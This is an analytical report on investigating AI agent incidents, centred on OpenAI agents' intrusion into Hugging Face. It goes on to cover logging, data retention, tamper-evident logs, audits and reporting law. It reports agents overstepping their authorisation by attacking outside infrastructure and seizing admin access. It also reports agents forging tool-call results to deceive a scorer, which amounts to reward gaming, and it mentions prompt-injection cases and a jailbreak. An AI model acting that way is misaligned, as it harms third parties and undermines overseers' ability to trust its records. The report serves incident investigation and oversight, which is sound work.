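OpenAI let three outside researchers study the transcripts. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from advanced AI. The results are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and the rest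 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The first batch of evidence, about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, was far from complete. To find out how much was missing, the researchers picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers traced only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. When it repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages, it traced 25%, and it estimated that the batch held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

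For the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. It had selected them with a simple rule, which was whether they contained the board's address. This time the researchers found a likely author for 99 of 100 random messages. One miss in 100 doesn't mean that exactly 1% was missing, but it does limit the gap. The largest missing share p that would still produce at most one miss 5% of the time satisfies

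(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.047.

The agents in the final set therefore probably wrote at least 95% of the messages. Wijk and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

This check worked because the researchers had two records from different sources. With only the transcripts, they could not have measured how much of the attack the first batch left out.

The researchers couldn't query the unreleased model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they saw almost nothing from before 7 July or after 13 July. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the agreed scope, so the investigation doesn't establish whether the staff on call in June made a defensible decision. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI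 retrieved.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the chain of thought to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed details of how it had trained the unreleased model. The researchers say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

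### Why the transcripts were imperfect evidence

Some of the agents' activity is missing from the transcripts. When the system reset an agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, the transcript lost the most recent actions. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. Other transcripts seem to end early.

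At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that an agent falsified, showing commands that never ran or results that never occurred. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out more careful forgeries, which would have been harder to spot.

The message board may not be fully reliable either. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. The researchers found failed attempts to change messages but no successful ones, and think it unlikely that agents altered the board much.

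The agents were much more open in their reasoning. They wrote plainly about deceiving the scorer, and the researchers found no sign that they had tried to disguise their chain of thought. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," which would have been a clear warning if anyone had read it at the time. In this incident, the reasoning was in some ways better evidence than the log of actions.

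The three researchers couldn't read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but aren't confident that they would have caught it.

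Even the motive remains somewhat unclear. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An analysis agent examined a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. Nobody checked these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact split.

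### Why each fact was missing

| Missing fact | Who had the evidence | Why it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which model attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | Nobody had examined the transcripts |
| How serious the message board was | OpenAI, from May onwards | Some staff saw it, but its importance was not understood |
| What the attack log showed | Hugging Face | There was too much to read by hand, and hosted models refused to help |
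| How OpenAI trained the unreleased model | OpenAI | OpenAI withheld it |
| When each agent acted | OpenAI, at least in part | The transcripts didn't include it, and OpenAI said recovering it all would take too long |
| What agents did just before a reset | Probably nobody | The transcripts lost it |
| What really ran behind a falsified entry | Perhaps nobody | The record was wrong |

Withholding fully explains only one row. It partly explains why the public had to wait for some of OpenAI's findings, though OpenAI was still investigating for much of that time. The falsified entries are a separate problem that more access would not have solved, because people could already read them. Investigators needed a second record that the agents couldn't change, such as Hugging Face's own logs.

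### Was opacity the obstacle?

Opacity barely hindered detection or containment. Hugging Face noticed the attack and ended it without knowing which model was involved. Access to the weights would hardly have helped with attribution, because OpenAI had the weights and still didn't know its agents were responsible.

Opacity mattered once Hugging Face wanted to identify the attacker. If it had been able to search OpenAI's records for its stolen credentials on 14 July, it would probably have identified the attacker that day, six days earlier than it did. But OpenAI could have run the same search at any time. The two companies were in touch by 17 July but did not compare credentials until three days later. Hugging Face was already safe from these agents by then, but on 19 July agents broke further into OpenAI's research systems.

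I think the case against opacity holds for the days after the attack, because Hugging Face had a motive to search and OpenAI didn't. It is less convincing for June, when OpenAI's own responders had the crucial facts and decided not to stop the test. An outsider with the same access would have helped only by judging those facts differently.

The case was also unusual because OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, so no stolen key, reseller or customer's privacy stood in the way of the investigation. OpenAI had kept full transcripts with the raw reasoning, which would not have existed for an ordinary customer with zero data retention. It also had strong reasons to cooperate after such a public incident, and gave the outside researchers about $400,000 worth of free model use. A small company attacked through an unknown customer's account could not expect similar records or cooperation.

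In some ways, a test of an unreleased model is harder to investigate than ordinary misuse. OpenAI had switched off its usual classifiers, which it says would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. Fingerprinting couldn't have identified the main model because nobody outside OpenAI had samples of its output to compare. OpenAI has since encrypted the model and blocked even its own researchers from using it. This is a sensible precaution, but investigators can no longer rerun the model to test their explanations of what it did.

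## What to log, who keeps it and for how long

The transcripts OpenAI gave the outside researchers contained the agents' commands and reasoning, but not the time of each action. Even a huge log can lack the one field an investigator needs, so it's worth deciding before an attack what to record.

### One action, field by field

Suppose a company has an agent that handles invoices. The agent reads an emailed invoice and changes a supplier's bank account number, and the next payment goes to a criminal. A useful record of the change would contain these fields:

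| Field | Example entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:27 UTC | What else happened just before and after |
| Account and user | The finance team's key, and the clerk who started the task | Whose permissions the agent was using |
| Model version | The model requested and the model that answered | Whether earlier tests of the model still apply |
| Input | The standing instructions and the clerk's request | Whether anyone asked for the change |
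| Retrieved material | The invoice, its sender and a hash of its text | Where a planted instruction could have come from |
| Tool call | "Update supplier", with the old and new account numbers | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | A success code from the accounting system | Whether it worked |
| Classifier decision | "Checked, no risk found" | Whether a safeguard missed the attack or never ran |

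The hash matters because an attacker can edit or delete a web page after an agent has read it. The result should come from the accounting system itself, since some agents in the Hugging Face intrusion wrote false results into their own transcripts.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines standard names for the data that programs report about their own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers most of the fields above. It has separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model that answered. A difference between them can reveal that the provider rerouted a request, but without attestation the second field records only what the provider claims.

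By default, programs that follow these conventions record metadata (the time, the model, the name of the tool) but no content. Customers have to opt in to record instructions, messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls. In the invoice case, the default log would show that the agent called "update supplier" at 14:03, but not the new account number or the invoice that led to the change. OpenTelemetry recommends that large or sensitive production systems put content in a separate store and keep only a reference to it in the main log. The company can then give many people access to the metadata and only a few investigators access to the content.

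The conventions are still changing and have moved to their own repository. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, advises companies to adopt them but track the version. If a field is renamed, a detection rule that looks for the old name may stop matching.

### Fourteen threats at eight stages

Zhang and colleagues offer a more ambitious list of what to record. They follow a request through eight stages:

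1. The user sends a prompt.
2. The application looks up the available tools.
3. The application sends a combined prompt to the model, which may also draw on documents or a long-term memory.
4. The model returns a partial answer or a plan for using tools.
5. The application runs the tools.
6. The application assembles a final prompt from the results.
7. The model writes its answer.
8. The application delivers the answer to the user.

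They then match records at these stages to fourteen kinds of threat. Six are attacks on the model's input or behaviour: prompt injection, adversarial inputs, gradual manipulation of its responses, denial of service, poisoning of live data and poisoning of the model. Four involve secrets: leaks of sensitive data, leaks between customers, leaks of training data and theft of the model. The other four are watermark removal, model drift, misinformation and misuse.

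The following examples come from their scheme. The last column adds who could keep each record when the model is hosted.

| Threat | Record | Who could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| False information planted in an agent's memory | Every change to the memory and its author, and which memories each answer used | Whoever stores the memory |
| A series of innocent-looking prompts that leads up to a harmful one | A safety score for each turn | The customer or the provider |
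| The same series of prompts | Drift in the model's internal values | The provider |
| An agent with too many permissions | Tool arguments and the user's own permissions | Whoever runs the tool |
| Tampering with the deployed model | A hash of the weights before loading | The provider |
| One customer's data reaching another through a shared cache | Cache hits where the requester isn't the owner | Whoever runs the cache |

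With the memory records, an investigator could find the source of an attack like ZombieAgent, in which an email planted instructions that leaked data in later conversations. The investigator would start from the leaking answer, find the memory it used, and trace that memory to the email.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rigorous audit logging is infeasible for anyone with only black-box access. That seems too strong for a company that builds its own assistant, because it can keep most of the records in the table that don't involve the model's internals. The conclusion is closer to the truth for a company that buys a finished assistant.

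One proposal is for cloud providers to offer "controlled observability interfaces", which would give outsiders enough signals to investigate an incident without revealing how the model works. The proposal doesn't specify the signals. Based on the cases so far, they might include the model version, the destinations of server-side tool calls, changes to memory, and the category of any classifier alert. In ShadowLeak, investigators could have answered the main question with OpenAI's record of the addresses its agent contacted, which contains nothing about the model's weights.

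*Enhancing AI Reliability* (Bregkou and Buker, 2024) already proposed a standard interface that would send a copy of every prompt and output to the customer's security tools. The copy would travel separately so that monitoring wouldn't slow down the answer.

Zhang and colleagues propose their scheme without measuring how many attacks it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. They acknowledge that having a language model inspect every request causes delays, and suggest running lightweight fixed checks on all requests and using the language model only for doubtful cases.

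### What the providers offer

Customers can already get some of these records, but what they get depends heavily on the product.

| Service | Records available to the customer | On by default? | How long the provider keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Administrative changes | No | No fixed period |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Conversations, tool calls, agent runs and administrative changes | Included, but the customer has to collect them | 30 days |
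| Claude API | Administrative and resource events | No | 6 years |
| Claude Enterprise | Events, chats and session transcripts | Event feed: no | Events: 6 years. Content: varies |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Metadata, with content available through the legal discovery tool | Yes | Depends on the licence and the customer's settings |
| Amazon Bedrock | Prompts and outputs, sent to the customer's own storage | No | The customer decides |
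| Gemini on Google's Vertex AI | Administrative events, with requests and responses as an option | Requests and responses: no | The customer decides for requests and responses |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's API customers have to record prompts and responses themselves, which is relatively easy because their own software sends the prompts and receives the answers. ChatGPT Enterprise customers depend more on the provider's log, but it can be quite detailed. The categories Elastic collects from it include memory access, requests to connected apps and custom agent runs.

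OpenAI keeps the ChatGPT compliance logs for only 30 days and tells customers who need them longer to download them continuously. Anthropic keeps its Activity Feed, which records who did what and when, for six years. After five years, the feed might still show that an employee opened a chat on a certain afternoon, even though the chat itself was deleted long before under the company's own retention policy.

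Recording also has to start before the attack. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, the feed starts when the customer first enables it and can't recover earlier events. In some organisations, an administrator can later switch it off. The feed logs that change, but events that occur while it is off can't be recovered. According to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, customers who have enabled audit logging must ask OpenAI's support staff to disable it. That makes it harder for an intruder with an administrator's password to stop the recording.

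According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, session transcripts contain prompts, answers, tool calls and results, but not the chain of thought, images or tool definitions. The API also omits Claude Code sessions that run through Bedrock or another company's cloud. By default, it cuts off each tool result after 10,000 bytes, though the customer can request about a hundred times as much. An instruction hidden near the end of a long web page could therefore be missing from the transcript an investigator first downloads.

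### What it costs to keep content

A customer can waste a lot of storage by logging an agent's input naively. At each step, the application usually sends the model the whole session so far. Suppose a session has 200 steps and each adds 8 kilobytes of text. Recording the full input every time would take

8 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 8 KB × 20,100 ≈ 161 MB,

while recording only what each step adds would take 1.6 MB. For a company with 1,000 such sessions a day that keeps its logs for six months, the totals are about 29 terabytes and 0.29 terabytes. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, that is about $590 a month or $6.

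Logging only the new material at each step gives an incomplete record if the application shortens or summarises old messages to save tokens, because the model's input is then no longer the sum of the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers may write early instructions designed to survive such a summary. The application should therefore log each summary as new material. A hash of the complete input would let an investigator check that they have reconstructed it correctly.

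Storage is thus a weak excuse for not keeping content. Searching the logs and paying people to investigate alerts will probably cost far more.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes logging compulsory for high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Three provisions matter here:

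- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation.
- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep these logs for at least six months, as far as they are under its control.
- Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

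Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. In 2026, the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Most of the systems in this report's cases would probably fall outside these rules, because an assistant that summarises email or an agent that writes code is not usually high-risk. The Act defines the "provider" of a high-risk system as whoever puts it on the market, which may be a customer of the company that hosts the model. If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on Claude, the firm has to keep the tool's logs. It can't keep Claude's raw chain of thought, which it never receives, and the articles don't require Anthropic to keep that merely because Anthropic supplied the model.

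The Act also gives little detail about which fields to record. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. These include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a company might comply with a log that omits the details an attack investigator would want most.

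### Logs that reveal tampering

An intruder or a dishonest employee may try to edit a log afterwards. A hash chain makes this detectable. Each entry gets a hash that depends on both the entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is a hash function. As a toy example, let H multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new entry and keep the last three digits. The entries are the number of emails an agent sent in each of three hours, 12, 3 and 7, and the chain starts from 0.

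- After the first hour, the hash is 12.
- After the second, it is 31 × 12 + 3 = 375.
- After the third, 31 × 375 + 7 = 11,632, so the hash is 632.

If someone later changes the 3 to a 1, the second hash becomes 373 and the last becomes 570, so anyone who wrote down 632 will notice. The toy function is easy to get around, because changing the 7 to 69 as well brings the last hash back to 632. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a replacement.

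Whoever controls the log can still rewrite it and recalculate every hash, or cut off the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. To prevent this, the log's keeper has to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control. If it does so every hour, a forger has at most an hour to alter an entry before the outsider holds a hash that covers it.

A hash chain can't reveal that an event was never logged or that an entry was false when it was written. If Microsoft had chained Copilot's audit log, the chain would still have been valid while Copilot was failing to record some of the files it read. Detecting either problem requires a second record from another system. If the accounting system shows that the invoice agent changed 41 suppliers and the agent's log contains only 40 changes, an investigator knows that one is missing and can find out which.

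Customers currently get little evidence that a provider's log is complete. OpenAI describes its compliance logs as immutable and append-only, but customers can't verify this. Anthropic's lists come without a total count or a checksum, and Anthropic suggests that customers store a hash of each record they export. A customer can use those hashes to detect later changes to the records in its copy, but not to find records that were missing before the export. To detect records deleted from the copy, the customer would also need to chain the hashes or store a list of them elsewhere.

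A company can keep a log that nobody can alter and still delete a person's data, as privacy law may require, if it chains only hashes of the content and stores the content separately. Deleting a message then leaves the chain intact. The company should add a random value to each message before hashing it and delete that value along with the message. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could test guesses about a short message against it.

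### Reasons not to keep everything

A full log contains whatever people told the assistant, which may include medical problems, legal advice and plans for an unannounced product. It also gives employers a detailed record of how their staff work. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI travel agent that books a flight correctly but leaks the customer's card number and security code because its logging software saves them in plain text.

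Such a store is also a target for theft. Anthropic's compliance interface allows 600 requests a minute, each returning up to 5,000 activity records, or 3 million records a minute in total. A company that generates 10,000 records a day has about 22 million after six years. A thief with the right key could in theory copy them all in under eight minutes. Those records are metadata, but another type of key also gives access to chats and files and, with a further permission, can delete them permanently. A security team should guard these keys at least as carefully as it guards the assistant. The team can also watch for misuse of the keys, because the feed records each use of the interface. For customers enrolled in its Access Transparency programme, Anthropic keeps recording those events even while the interface is off. Its list of event types includes one for an Anthropic employee accessing customer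 data.

Providers also have commercial secrets to protect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a competitor who collects an agent's reasoning and uses it to train a low-cost imitation. Detailed classifier scores could also help an attacker, who could reword a prompt until its score fell below the threshold. This is a good reason not to publish exact scores, but a much weaker reason not to tell a customer that a request triggered an alert for, say, data theft.

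Logs can also serve purposes nobody had in mind when they were made. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, who wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. It overrode users' deletions and OpenAI's usual 30-day limit for ordinary ChatGPT conversations and much API traffic. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already set aside.

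The order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored content of theirs to preserve. That gives a law firm or a hospital a strong practical reason to choose zero data retention.

### Zero data retention

OpenAI lists several API features that may store content even for customers with zero data retention. Two of them, stored conversations and its agents service, keep content until someone deletes it. Data that an agent sends to an outside tool falls under the retention policy of that tool's owner. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that it suspects show child sexual abuse, which US law requires it to report. A security team that relies on zero retention should check each feature it uses. A team investigating an incident should do the same, since some evidence may have survived.

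The main objection to zero retention is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* describes a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could come from an honest researcher. A provider that deletes the first conversation before the second begins can't connect them.

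Anthropic requires business customers who use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to accept 30-day data retention, while OpenAI has previewed a safety system with zero retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic conceded in a risk report that its requirement would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" but considered it essential.

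OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing in August 2026. The customer stores its own prompts and responses, and automated systems look for patterns across them, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content but the customer controls the encryption keys. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity but see none of the content. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

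This arrangement seems to work well when an honest customer's employee or agent misbehaves, because the customer has the evidence, knows about the alert and wants to investigate. It works much less well when the customer is the attacker, who can refuse to share the content and may be able to destroy it. OpenAI could still close the account, but a victim who asked what the attacker had done would get little more than a category. OpenAI says attackers may coordinate across accounts, and it is unclear how well the system can compare content that different customers hold.

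OpenAI has to approve customers for zero retention, which limits the practical risk. Consumer ChatGPT plans never had it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A criminal who opens a new account will usually leave ordinary logs. A key stolen from an approved company is a more serious problem, although the company would have good reason to cooperate.

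The two companies' positions are also closer than they appear from their announcements. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for specific models, with notice. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that people don't normally read. It may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff review it, where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

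### Four compromises

The simplest compromise is to keep everything for a short time, but its value depends on how quickly someone starts looking. OpenAI identified its agents' attack on Hugging Face nine days after it began, so a 30-day log would have been enough. It found the Medicare breach after 54 days, and Anthropic found its earliest incident after about three months. Both companies still had the records because these were their own tests, but a 30-day log of a customer's requests would no longer have covered the start of either incident. Keeping logs for six months would have covered all these incidents, and probably much of the traffic in the months-long SesameOp intrusion, but it would also leave six times as much data for a thief to steal.

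A provider could instead delete the content early and keep only a hash of each long, random-looking string in a session, such as a password, an access token or a planted marker. A hash of a whole prompt would be nearly useless to a victim, who would need the exact prompt to find a match. If 10 million sessions a day contain 50 such strings each, and an entry takes 32 bytes including a session number and a time, the index of hashes grows by 16 gigabytes a day, or about 5.8 terabytes a year. A victim could then submit a stolen credential months later and learn whether it had passed through the service. Such an index would probably have linked Hugging Face's credentials to OpenAI's agents even if OpenAI had deleted the transcripts.

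Such an index would not record what happened in the session, and it would miss an agent that read the credential only in encrypted form. It would also have to leave out short or predictable strings. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion hashes a second could test them all in a second. Customers with zero data retention might reasonably object that even hashes are retained data.

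Encrypted escrow keeps the content but prevents any one party from reading it alone. As a small example, suppose the decryption key is 5; real systems use enormous numbers. The provider picks a random number, say 3, and calculates 5 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The results, 8, 0 and 3, are the shares. The provider keeps the first, gives the second to the customer and the third to an independent trustee, and then deletes the key. Any two shares are enough to recover the line 5 + 3x and therefore the key, while a single share is compatible with all eleven possible keys.

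With this arrangement, a thief who breaks into one organisation can't read the logs, and the provider and trustee can open them together if the customer is the attacker. They couldn't do that if only the customer controlled the keys. But a government could compel two of the holders to cooperate, and everyone has to trust that the provider deleted the key. Escrow also doesn't help the provider notice an attack, because nobody can search the encrypted content until two holders agree to open it.

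Lastly, the provider can keep its ordinary logs and search them when a victim asks, as in the marker searches that Chocron and colleagues propose. This exposes the least data to outsiders, but the provider may delete the evidence before the request has been checked. If a victim reports an attack on day 25 of a 30-day retention period, only five days remain. The provider could solve this by freezing any matching sessions as soon as a plausible request arrives and deciding later whether anyone may read them. A mistaken freeze would do little harm, since it would only keep an innocent customer's data, unread, for a few more weeks.

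## Outside audits and required disclosures

Good logs help outsiders only if the provider shares what it finds in them. Independent auditors could inspect the provider and publish their conclusions, or a law could require the provider to report certain events. Auditors can see much more than a provider would publish, but so far most audits have been voluntary. A law would also cover providers that are reluctant to share, but most required reports go to a regulator rather than to the company that was attacked.

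### Four levels of audit

Providers release most major models with a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Outside testers often contribute, but most have only black-box access. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit the testers' methods and sometimes their names. They propose "frontier AI auditing", in which independent experts use confidential information to check a leading developer's safety and security claims. The auditors would also judge the developer's practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards.

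The proposal covers the whole company because an auditor can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. Someone who tests only the public models can miss a more dangerous internal one, such as the unreleased model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Tools that are safe separately may be dangerous when an agent combines them. A company may also guard its public API well but store the weights where a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards.

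The version that outsiders test may also differ from the version that customers get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so customers had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

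Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in an audit's conclusions. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What auditors could still miss | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, its chain of thought, the option to switch classifiers off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and undisclosed systems | Already |
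| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in anything not sampled, and deliberate concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All weights and training data, safety-related internal messages, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
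| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs and dates are loose estimates from January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

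A security team could learn things from a second-level audit that it can't learn from a system card. Suppose a company reports in its system card that a classifier blocked 99% of malicious requests in a test. The auditors could repeat a sample of the company's tests, look for worse results it left out, and check whether it followed its own rules for releasing the model. They could also compare the audited model's answers with those of the public service, much as Gao and colleagues did with commercial endpoints. The team could then better decide which provider to use and how much access to give the model.

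An audit report would not help the team identify the account behind a recent attack. Auditors who see only samples of the logs may also miss rare incidents, such as the six test runs in which Claude models broke into real systems. A better test might be to plant a harmless imitation of an intrusion in the logs and see how long the company takes to find it.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

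Auditors who see weights or training methods could leak them, so companies have good reasons to control access. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors secured company computers or having them work on site. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members can see confidential material but take no part in decisions where they could exploit it. A provider could also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything, and make auditors liable for leaks.

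Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them could train the model to pass. Secure hardware can hide the weights from the auditors and the questions from the developer at the same time. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft, a software framework from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

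At the highest levels, auditors would also have to find systems that a company hasn't mentioned. One method is to check how the company used its computing power. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for 6.9 million. The other 300,000 could be idle time or poor bookkeeping, but they would also be enough to train OPEN-1B, the small auditable model, about nine times, so the auditors would need to investigate.

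If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The signatories pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

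Anthropic has since partly kept its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access. METR had helped to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report that METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's approval but receive less information. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

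OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review some of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The table compares the three arrangements whose public terms are most detailed.

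| Evaluator | Team or length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and staff whom Anthropic encourages to talk | Redactions only in listed categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Confidential details, and anything staff say that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
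| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | Confidential details and all results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because most of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ran on such a model. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over OpenAI will see them, but customers will not.

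Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

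These restrictions could hinder incident investigations. The staff who noticed models reaching the internet in May, or who let the hacking test continue in June, might have known useful details that no transcript contained. An assessor who can talk only to approved people about an agreed subject might never hear about such events.

### Incident reports required by law

Some disclosure duties are already in force. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how providers can comply, including deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows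 California's law closely, and its duties start on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who receives the information | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days |
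| EU code of practice | A death | The same | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm, such as harm to someone's health | The same | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | An imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

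Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, request access to a model through an API or to its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore require access that embedded evaluators have to negotiate.

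The deadlines run from the provider's discovery of an incident, so they don't help while nobody has read the evidence. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI found the breach on 11 August. If all three sets of rules had been in force and had covered the breach, reports would have been due on 14 August in New York, 16 August in the EU and 26 August in California, at least eight weeks after the break-in. All three reports would have been due before OpenAI warned Services Australia on 10 September, but none would have gone to that agency.

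### Models used only inside a company

The EU AI Act's incident-reporting duty may not cover the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the duty applies when a provider places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with this one. The Act also exempts models used only for research and development before release. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, so an argument that OpenAI had to report the incident would have to rest mainly on what those agents did.

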